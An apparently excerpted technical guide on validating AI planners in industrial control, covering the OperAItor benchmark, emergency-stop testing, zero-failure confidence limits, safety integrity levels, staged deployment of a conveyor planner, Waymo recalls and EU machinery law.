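In the pendulum, the same two angle sensors supply the neural network, the monitor and the fallback, so a stuck sensor would mislead all three. *OperAItor*, by Vyas and Mercangöz, is an entirely simulated benchmark for language-model agents that respond to faults in a chemical plant. Its interlocks, by contrast, do not share sensors with the agent.

Its eleven protective interlocks read the true state of the simulated process, while the ordinary controllers and the agent use measurements that can be noisy or biased. In one fault, the reactor's pressure gauge reads 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controller tries to hold the reading at 3.0 bar, which pushes the true pressure toward 4.2 bar. The interlock acts when the true pressure reaches 4.0 bar. If it used the biased gauge, it would read only 2.8 bar at that moment and would not act until the true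 pressure reached 5.2 bar.

This choice keeps the protective decision correct, so the benchmark can isolate what happens before and after it. The simulator records the ordinary controller's request, the agent's change, the interlock's override and what reaches the plant. For example, an interlock can correctly command a fully open vent while a faulty valve opens only 20%. If the record ended with the interlock's command, this would look like successful protection.

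The benchmark cannot show what happens when the interlock's own sensor sticks, drifts or responds late. It also omits false trips caused by noise and faults that affect several sensors at once, such as a blocked pipe that feeds two pressure gauges. To test these on a bench, engineers would give the interlock its own simulated sensors and inject faults into one of them, then into all of them at once.

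Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. When the small language model GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions and the software checked only whether its commands were executable, the number fell to 9. Using a second call to the same model as a judge raised it to 11, while checking proposals with fixed rules or a simulation lowered it to 5. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have prevented the stop.

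These results measure production. In most of the plant stops, the protection worked as intended, so 5 stops instead of 18 does not mean that the agent prevented 13 accidents. Each combination of model, checking method and scenario ran only once. The simulation used to check proposals was an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no real plant can be simulated exactly. The process clock was also paused while the model decided, so the benchmark cannot test the stalled-model fault in the fault list.

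### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is a safety function, which engineers build and certify separately from ordinary control. People use it when the ordinary controls have failed or may be about to. If the signal had to pass through the gate, it would depend on the gate's operating system, database and network, any of which may be the reason for the stop. D'Agati and colleagues exempt ordinary stops from most of the gate's checks, but they route emergency stops outside the gate, through a safety PLC or the robot's safety controller.

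A stop with its own button can still share parts with the normal control path, such as a power supply, a network switch or a contactor (the heavy relay that connects the motor to its supply). The team should trace both paths and list every shared part. An isolated partition on the same chip, as in the pendulum, protects the fallback from errors in the neural network's software, but not from a power supply failure that stops the whole chip.

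The emergency stop also needs its own evidence. The 660 trials of the stop rule ran without a contactor or a motor, so they don't show that the stop would cut power to a real motor. A trial with the gate working can't show that the emergency stop works independently of it, since the gate might have stopped the belt. Testers should press the button with the gate crashed and the network unplugged, and again while a script sends restart commands as fast as it can. They should measure the voltage at the motor and the movement of the belt, and check that the belt stays still when somebody releases the button.

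This test should also include faults. Emergency-stop circuits often have two channels, so that one broken wire or stuck contact doesn't disable the stop. Testers can open one channel at a time and check that the other still stops the belt and that the circuit then blocks the next start. A bench with a simulated motor can test this logic, but testing whether the real contactor opens under full motor current requires the real motor.

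## How much a run of passed tests proves

An emergency stop that fails on average once in 100 presses has about a 60% chance of passing 50 presses in a row. A tester who records 50 successes therefore has some evidence that the stop works, but can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. A longer run of successes would rule out lower failure rates.

### Zero failures in n trials

Let p be the probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%:

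(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 50 presses the limit is 5.8%, which means that a stop with a higher failure rate would pass all 50 less than 5% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below 5.8% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely each failure rate was before the test.

The experiments on stale commands, stop commands and generated control code supply four such records.

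| Test | Record | Exact limit | 3/n | Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version-conditional restarts on a software PLC | 0 of 180 stale | 1.65% | 1.67% | 2.1% |
| Restarts after a stop, one release mode | 0 of 330 released | 0.90% | 0.91% | 1.2% |
| Legitimate scripts at the ion-trap gate | 0 of 631 refused | 0.47% | 0.48% | 0.60% |
| Version-conditional restarts on an emulated controller | 0 of 1,100 stale | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.35% |

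*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* gives limits of 2.1%, 1.2% and 0.35%, which are Wilson values. With no failures in n trials, the Wilson formula reduces to 3.84/(n + 3.84). The result is approximate, and it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one. The exact formula with 2.5% gives 2.0% for 180 trials, so most of the difference between the Wilson limit and the exact one-sided limit comes from using two sides instead of one.

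A tester should also count the trials that challenged the safeguard. In the series of 1,100, many pauses came early enough for the gate to detect them or too late to matter. On the same schedule, 567 of 1,100 unconditional commands ran on a paused line. Probably only about that many version-conditional commands were stale when they reached the controller, so the limit for stale commands is about 0.53%. On the software PLC, only about one in six unconditional commands ran on a paused line, so the 180 trials contained about 30 real challenges, and the limit rises from 1.65% to 9.5%.

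A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 2.6% for 180 trials. If engineers then repair the fault, they can't delete the failure and keep the 179 successes, because the old program produced them.

### The slowest delay in a sample

A team can use the same reasoning to work out how many delay measurements it needs. Only one delay in 1,000 exceeds the 99.9th percentile, so the probability that n independent measurements all stay at or below it is 0.999^n. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995. With that many measurements, an engineer can be 95% confident that the longest measured delay exceeds the 99.9th percentile, and can use that delay as a cautious estimate of the percentile.

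| Measurements | Percentile that the slowest exceeds, with 95% confidence | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74th | The ISO rule for measuring a safeguard's response time |
| 100 | 97th | The most timed calls per configuration in *VLA-HWBench* |
| 299 | 99th | |
| 2,995 | 99.9th | |
| 10,000 | 99.97th | The control loop of the rotary pendulum |

Ten measurements can be enough for a brake whose stopping time varies by only a few milliseconds, but they reveal little about a language model with occasional long delays. In a fast loop, even delays beyond the 99.97th percentile can occur often. The pendulum's controller runs 250 cycles a second, so if 0.03% of them are slower than the slowest measurement, one of these slow cycles occurs about every 13 seconds.

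Slow measurements also tend to cluster, for example while the processor is hot, so 10,000 consecutive cycles provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent measurements. It's better to spread the cycles over several days, restarts and temperatures.

### Failures per hour

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If dangerous failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/t.

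IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or often, or a range of failures per demand for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's figures for how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify.

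| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Time on one bench | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 342 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 |
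| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |

The required hours correspond to the strict end of each range, so showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure. Even one hundred benches would need almost three and a half years. The standard offers these figures as guidance, in an informative annex. A long test record alone does not give a system a SIL.

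Failures per demand are much easier to test. A robot finger could press an emergency stop 300 times in an afternoon. At one press every ten seconds, 30,000 presses would take three and a half days, but the contactor would wear during the test, so the later presses would not show how reliable a new one is.

#### Running the test faster

A pure software simulation can run faster than real time. If it runs at 1,000 times real time on each of 100 computers, it covers 3 million simulated hours in 30 hours. A real PLC can't be sped up this way, because its scan takes 10 ms and its timers count real seconds.

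A bench can save time by skipping the hours when nothing happens. Suppose the planner requests two restarts an hour in the factory, and one trial on the bench takes 30 seconds. The bench then tests an hour's worth of restarts in a minute. At that rate, 3 million hours of operation take 50,000 hours to test, which is 5.7 years on one bench or about a year on six.

Restarting before each short trial only helps test for failures that depend on the restarts. If the script resets the PLC before every 30-second trial, it will never expose the version counter overflow in the Messina program, which happens after 327 seconds. Daniels and Tudor make the same point with a million copies of a program that each run for one hour. The runs total a million hours but provide no evidence that any copy can run for two hours.

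Engineers can also accelerate wear, for example by stopping the belt with a heavier load than usual. They need to know how load relates to wear to convert the result into years of normal use. Software usually has no comparable quantity to increase, because a program fails on particular combinations of inputs and doesn't wear out under stress.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

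Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. This requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so a single test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 test systems, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

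Butler and Finelli then examine two apparent shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend held, the program would reach the flight-control target only after programmers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

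The other shortcut is redundancy. If a gate and an interlock each miss one bad command in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss the same command only once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each would support the individual figures, while testing the combined figure directly takes 3 million. But if both read the same stuck sensor, they may fail together almost every time, so multiplying the individual figures saves work only if the team can justify independence without running those 3 million trials.

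Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Such an experiment can refute independence when joint failures are common, but it can't confirm independence when joint failures are extremely rare. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failures.

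Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating what an observer should believe after a test. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another year. An observer can give even odds to another billion hours only after seeing a billion.

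Daniels and Tudor object to any use of failure rates for software. A program that fails in a given state with a given input will fail every time that combination recurs, so they doubt that it has a constant probability of failure. They imagine a program that handles 29 February incorrectly. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020. Its failure rate under the 3/t formula would be below one in 11,680 hours, yet it would fail the next day.

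Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend probabilities as the natural way to express uncertainty about such faults. Without them, engineers can't compare two certification methods by how often approved systems later cause accidents. They also say that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that they never proposed the fixed number others have attributed to them. A team testing the conveyor can use both sides' advice by reporting the 3/n limit and also setting the clock forward to 29 February, which finds that fault without waiting up to four years for the date.

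### Adding evidence from outside the test

Test results are stronger evidence when combined with earlier experience. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next system to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a team has built eight gates and all were sound, the probability that the ninth will be sound is 90%.

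Suppose a gate is either free of faults, with a probability of 90%, or releases one stale command in 1,000. A fault-free gate is certain to pass 1,100 trials, and the faulty one passes them with a probability of 33%. After 1,100 passes, the probability of a fault-free gate is therefore

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33) = 96%.

After 5,000 passes, the probability that the gate works is 99.9%. But if a faulty gate would release only one stale command in a million, the probability after 1,100 passes is still 90%. The tests add confidence that the gate is free of fairly frequent failures, but confidence about rare ones still comes almost entirely from the earlier experience.

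That experience has to be relevant. Experience with eight conveyor gates provides little evidence about a ninth gate for a robot arm, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses declaring accidents extremely improbable often turn out to be wrong.

#### Proving a small part correct

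Engineers can check every case if a part is small enough. The version check in the PLC compares two 16-bit numbers, which have about 4.3 billion possible pairs. A computer that tests a million pairs a second would finish in 72 minutes and could establish that the comparison never accepts two different numbers. This is much stronger evidence about the comparison than 1,100 successful restarts.

A proof's value depends on which property the engineers choose to prove. The system can compare version numbers correctly even if the counter returns to an old value after an overflow. If the engineers also tried to prove that no version number ever recurs, the proof would fail and expose the fault.

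Formal proof extends this kind of reasoning to programs with too many cases to list. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only if engineers design the system for it. For AI-driven control, that favours a short final check in the PLC over a gate with many features. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain an error, and that it covers a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. For example, a proof about the PLC program can't reveal a welded relay contact.

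#### Testing dangerous moments more often

If a dangerous situation is rare in operation, the tester can create it in every trial and then correct for its rarity. Suppose one restart in 1,000 meets a pause during the unprotected interval. In 1,100 trials with such a pause, the gate never fails, so the limit for this situation is 0.27%. The limit for stale releases of this kind across all restarts is then

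0.001 × 0.0027 = 2.7 in a million.

An ordinary series would need 1.1 million restarts to support the same claim. The full method, importance sampling, applies such a correction to each trial by dividing the situation's frequency in operation by its frequency in the test.

The result can be no more accurate than the assumed frequency. In the job-shop log from the Messina study, the timing of the decisions alone changed this frequency by a factor of more than 100, and the final limit would change by the same factor. The method also does not cover dangerous situations that the tester hasn't thought of.

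Dangerous encounters are rare for cars too, and studies cited in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) had already applied importance sampling to lane changes. Feng and colleagues (2023) went further and tested a real, moving vehicle among simulated cars, so a collision with one of them could not injure anyone. They used dense reinforcement learning, which concentrates the simulated drivers' training on safety-critical moments.

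Later work has built on this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. Reinforcement learning receives little feedback when the important events are rare, so *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes guiding it more frequently with risk fields, which assign a level of danger to each situation. Learned searches like these are good at finding failures, but to calculate a failure rate from the results, testers still have to know how often the same encounters occur on the road.

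### When the formulas give the wrong answer

All the limits above assume independent trials, but repeated runs often share a cause. The 1,100 restarts came from five separate campaigns, and D'Agati and colleagues warn that trials within a campaign share timing and equipment. They therefore treat the range across campaigns as the measure of how well a result repeats. A common correction for shared causes replaces n with

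n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of trials per campaign and r the correlation between them. With m = 220 and r = 0.05, the 1,100 trials count as about 92, and the limit rises from 0.27% to 3.2%. If every trial in a campaign were certain to have the same result, r would be 1. The team would then have five trials and a limit of 45%. A record without failures can't reveal r, so testers have to vary the conditions deliberately, with restarts, different computers and different days.

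The formulas also assume that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Wang and colleagues assembled the 631 legitimate scripts for the test, so the limit of 0.47% holds only for a similar mix of scripts. The gate is deterministic, so submitting one script 631 times would have counted as a single trial.

A learned planner may answer the same request differently each time. If it proposes a dangerous restart in 10% of runs of one scenario, a single run will miss this nine times out of ten, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But running each of 20 scenarios 50 times does not give 1,000 independent trials, because all 50 runs of a scenario share the same jam and alarm list. To estimate an average failure rate, it's usually better to run many randomly chosen scenarios once each, and to use repeated runs for the scenarios where a failure would do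 the most harm. The planner's requests after a refusal also belong to the same trial, because each depends on the answer to the last.

A wrong plant model can make a precise result useless. If the simulated brake is stronger than the real one, 3 million hours on the bench will put a tight limit on overruns of the simulated belt, but not of the real one. The program that decides whether each trial passed can also be wrong, for instance if it checks the commanded speed instead of the measured speed. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the pass criterion more important. If a team sees a 5% chance that its bench hides a certain kind of failure, no number of passed trials on that bench will remove this doubt, and the team would learn more from a few dozen stops on the real belt.

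## Moving to the real plant, and what stays unvalidated

The team can learn from the real belt only by letting the AI system start it. Engineers usually grant this permission in stages. Each stage exposes the system to something the bench lacked, while the possible harm is still small.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes such stages for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By the 3/t formula, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. The mileage is therefore more useful for exposing vehicles to unfamiliar conditions than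 for proving a low accident rate.

### A plan for the conveyor

The conveyor team can write its own stages, and the numbers in this plan are examples. The emergency stop, the guard-door interlock and the version check in the PLC stay active in every stage.

| Stage | Entry condition | What it newly tests | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commands logged, motor disconnected | Bench trials passed, and the bench matches recorded belt runs | Real sensors, alarms and operators' habits | The gate releases a restart that an operator judges dangerous |
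| 2. Low speed and force, nobody in the area | 300 logged restart requests, no dangerous release | Real motor, brake and wiring | The belt moves after a refusal, or stops later than the bench predicted |
| 3. Full speed, nobody in the area | Stopping distances within 10% of the prediction | Full load, real cartons, real jams | A carton falls, or the belt overruns its limit |
| 4. Supervised production | Fault and emergency-stop trials passed on the real line | People and ordinary working days | The supervisor has to refuse a dangerous restart or stop the belt |
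| 5. Wider authority | 600 supervised requests, none dangerous | Operation without a person confirming each restart | An unwanted start, or a relevant change to the system |

In the logging stage, operators run the line from the local panel as usual. The planner and the gate read the real sensors, and a second PLC with the same program receives the released commands. Its motor output is connected only to a recorder. An experienced operator later watches video of each stoppage and marks when a restart would have been safe, without seeing the gate's decision. At two requests an hour over two eight-hour shifts a day, 300 requests take a little over nine days. If none of the releases is dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous releases is about 1% per request. The log also shows how often somebody pauses the line just after a decision, which the bench team could only assume.

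However, the operators control the belt, not the planner. If the planner would have restarted it at 10:15 and the operator waits until 10:17, nobody learns whether a second carton would have jammed in those two minutes.

The next stage closes this loop at low energy. Lowering the belt speed from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s cuts the energy of a moving carton by a factor of 25, because energy grows with the square of speed. The motor can still pull with full force at low speed, so engineers have to limit its current as well. They should set both limits in the motor drive, where the planner can't change them.

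Some problems also don't appear at low speed. During a four-second planning delay, the belt moves 0.4 m at low speed and 2 m at full speed, so a slow planner looks harmless in low-speed trials. Cartons that slide into a stop at 0.1 m/s may topple at 0.5 m/s. The team therefore repeats the timing trials at full speed behind a locked barrier, with real cartons and a dummy in place of the technician.

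In supervised production, a person who can see the whole belt confirms each restart. The success rate now depends on the planner, the gate and the supervisor together, so the team should count every dangerous request as a failure even if the supervisor refused it. To check whether the supervisor's attention fades after hundreds of approvals, the team can occasionally insert a wrong request while the drive is disabled and record whether the supervisor notices.

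The planner's authority should expand in one respect at a time. It might first restart the belt on its own after a sensor fault but not after a jam, then after small jams, then on the night shift. A cap, such as three automatic restarts an hour, limits how often the planner can repeat a mistake.

How far back engineers should go depends on which evidence the failure contradicts. If a heavy load makes the belt overrun, the brake model on the bench was wrong, and they need to recheck every result that used it. If the supervisor refuses a restart because a ladder is leaning on the belt, the motor measurements are still valid, but the planner and gate should return to logging. Engineers should also reproduce the failure on the bench before they accept a repair. If they can't, the bench probably lacks something that contributed to the failure.

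### What the bench leaves open

Even a team that completes all five stages will not have tested everything. Dummies or low-energy trials can narrow some gaps. For others, the team can only limit what the AI system is able to do.

| Matter | Why a bench leaves it open | Physical test at lower risk | Limit for what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with people and materials | Simulated skin and cardboard behave as the programmer assumed | Force-measuring dummies, low speed | Speed and motor force |
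| Wear | A simulated brake does not age by itself | Worn parts, heavy loads, many stops | Number of starts between inspections |
| Weather and dirt | The model contains only known disturbances | Dust, spray and heat on single parts | Permitted temperature and visibility |
| Human reactions | Scripted operators don't get tired or impatient | Trials with people and a disconnected motor | Tasks that need a person's approval |
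| Several machines interacting | The bench usually has one line and one planner | Two lines at low speed, nobody nearby | Number of machines that may start at once |
| Hazards nobody modeled | Nobody put them into the simulation | None aimed at them, though logging may reveal some | Speed, force, area and running time |
| Severe injury | A realistic trial would hurt somebody | Dummies at full energy | Hazardous equipment withheld from the system |

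Contact shows how far a low-energy test can go. If an impact behaves like the compression of a spring, the energy of motion, ½mv², turns into spring energy, ½kx², and the peak force is

F = v · √(k·m),

where v is the speed, m the moving mass and k the stiffness of the contact. With 40 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the force is 173 N at 0.1 m/s and 866 N at 0.5 m/s. A dummy can confirm the first value safely, but the straight line up to the second is an assumption, because flesh and cardboard stiffen or tear.

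When a hand is trapped, by contrast, the force comes mainly from the motor. A torque of 20 N·m on a drum with a 5 cm radius pulls with 400 N at either speed. A dummy hand with a force sensor can measure this force too, but it won't reproduce a person's reactions, such as pulling away or reaching for the carton with the other hand.

People also change their behavior as they get used to a machine. A technician who has seen the gate block every restart during a jam may stop pressing the pause button before reaching in. The gate then no longer gets the signal it needs to block a restart. A one-afternoon trial is unlikely to show this change, and a bench test can't show it unless someone wrote it into the script.

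Several machines can create a hazard that none of them creates alone. Suppose two lines feed the same table, and each planner waits until the table has room for six cartons. If both detect six free places and restart together, twelve cartons arrive, even though each gate has correctly checked its own line. A bench with two simulated lines would catch this case, but with ten planners there are too many combinations for anyone to list.

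A protective response can be a hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner started to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most faults, and the taxi would probably have passed a test of that fallback alone.

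A limit on authority helps against hazards nobody foresaw because it works regardless of the cause. If the drive can't pull with more than 100 N, a bad prompt, a software fault and a cleaner leaning on a keyboard all produce at most 100 N. Testers only need to check the limit at the motor. The drawback is that a belt this weak may not move a full load. Some risk of harm also remains, because 100 N can still injure a finger in a narrow gap.

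### Robotaxis on flooded roads and closed freeways

Faults can remain after staged testing, as they did at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars have still handled some conditions badly enough to require recalls. The stated causes of these faults come from Waymo's own reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

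On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water.

Waymo changed its weather rules and maps the same day to keep its cars away from times and places with a high risk of such flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The interim changes restrict when and where the cars drive but don't fix how they respond to water, and they depend on predicting where floods will occur. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways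 after construction zone incidents*).

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 dated events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

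The April and May events had similar outcomes but different causes, so success with ramp signs would have been little evidence that the cars could handle cones. The seven May events also show how a fleet differs from a set of human drivers. All the cars run similar software, so the same layout of cones can mislead one after another on the same day.

Waymo began to install new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The cars now recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed down when they might be in one. The new weighting could presumably affect how the cars avoid other hazards, so a retest limited to construction zones would be too narrow.

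Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the recall file, Waymo had narrowed the permitted operating conditions on 6 November. The last three incidents therefore happened despite the new limits.

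California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too and continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to returning to the supervised stage of the conveyor plan.

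| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits by weather and map, final remedy in development at filing |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove at speed | New software by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and continued | No driverless freeway trips, remedy in development |
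| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off before an officer allowed it | New software by 6 November |

The recall over manual traffic control resembles the stale-command problem in reverse, because the software stopped following an order that was still valid. A car stopped correctly for a police officer's signal, then passing traffic hid the officer from view. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that Waymo finished the update on 6 November. Now that testers know about this fault, they could easily reproduce it on a bench by hiding the simulated officer after the signal.

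A repair needs its own field evidence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cases in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete count of violations because someone has to see and report each one.

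#### The fleet's injury record

Waymo's overall safety figures, all produced by the company itself, look much better than this list. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at the time of the school-bus recall, Waymo claimed 80% fewer injury-causing crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury incidents than human drivers. It later claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

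In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. This supports the claim that the cars are improving but does not show how they compare with human drivers. The newspaper also reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. The number of accidents can rise in this way even while the rate per mile falls.

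A fleet can have a good injury record and still have a dangerous fault, because closed freeway lanes make up so few of its miles that even frequent errors there hardly change the overall rate. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver may reasonably care most about that rate, but a road worker behind the cones needs to know what happens in the closed lanes.

According to Waymo, none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. By the formula for zero failures, 11 incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% per incident. Three of the incidents happened on a single day and may share a cause, which makes the evidence even weaker. The DMV had good reason to act before anybody was hurt.

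### Which changes void earlier evidence

Each test result depends on certain parts and conditions, and it is no longer valid when one of them changes in a way that could alter the result. Repairs, new prompts and replacement cameras all count as changes.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that may still stand | Where to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Quality of proposals, inference time, behavior after a refusal | Gate tests with prepared commands, stopping distance at a fixed top speed | Bench for timing, then logging |
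| Prompt | Quality of proposals, and timing if the answers get longer | The same as for a new model | Replay of logged cases, then logging |
| PLC or drive firmware | Scan timing, version check, fault response, stopping distance | The model's proposals from unchanged inputs | Bench |
| Sensor | Delay, detection errors, proposals based on its data | Motor and brake measurements | Bench, then logging |
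| Site | Network delay, frequency of pauses, other routes to the PLC, human habits | Proofs about unchanged code | New measurements, then logging |

A team that recorded what each claim depends on before testing can use that record to choose what to retest. Suppose a technician replaces the conveyor's camera with one that takes 30 ms longer to deliver an image. The engineers would retest the planner's reaction time and its ability to recognize a jam, since both depend on the camera, but not the brake's stopping time, since the safety controls don't use this camera.

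The list can be incomplete, so the team should add two sets of old cases to the retest. The first contains every case that has exposed a failure, because a change can bring back a repaired fault. The second is a random sample of ordinary cases that, according to the list, the change shouldn't affect. If results in the random sample change, the list is missing something, and the team should widen the retest.

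For a new prompt, much of this takes little work. The engineers replay 300 randomly chosen restart situations from the log and compare the new requests with the old ones. If none differs in a way that matters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such differences is about 1%. If the model's answers vary between runs, the engineers also need to replay the old prompt several times to measure how much the requests differ without any change. Replay covers only the first request, so if the new prompt makes the planner more persistent after a refusal, the team will notice only when the gate is running and can refuse.

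Changes the team did not make are easier to miss. A provider may update a hosted model, or a maintenance contractor may install drive firmware during a night shift. The gate can check the versions of the model, prompt, PLC program and firmware against a list of tested combinations and withdraw the planner's authority if the current combination isn't listed. Components that don't report a version need a routine test, such as a timed stop at the start of each week.

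The count of failure-free hours restarts for each claim that lapsed. If the model changes every month, the team will never collect more than a month of evidence about the planner as a whole. This is a reason to base safety claims on parts that change slowly, such as the PLC check, the force limit in the drive and the emergency stop.

### What laws and standards require

Yang and colleagues distinguish requirements that carry over from ordinary software, such as limits on data collection, from those that arise only when an AI system acts physically. The second group includes functional safety certification, for example of an emergency stop, which means that much of the law for AI-controlled machinery is the law that covers machinery in general.

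In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give the uncorrected date, 14 January. The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behavior. It also requires this assessment for machinery with such systems built in, if those systems perform safety functions.

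This rule would probably not cover the conveyor's planner, because the emergency stop and the interlocks work without the planner. It could cover a learned camera model that stops the belt when it detects a hand. Manufacturers may dispute whether a model that no longer learns after delivery is self-evolving, so they should settle that question with an assessment body early.

The Regulation also prohibits a self-evolving control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. A physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan may count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, so a factory that gives its planner control of the belt speed could become responsible for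 a new conformity assessment.

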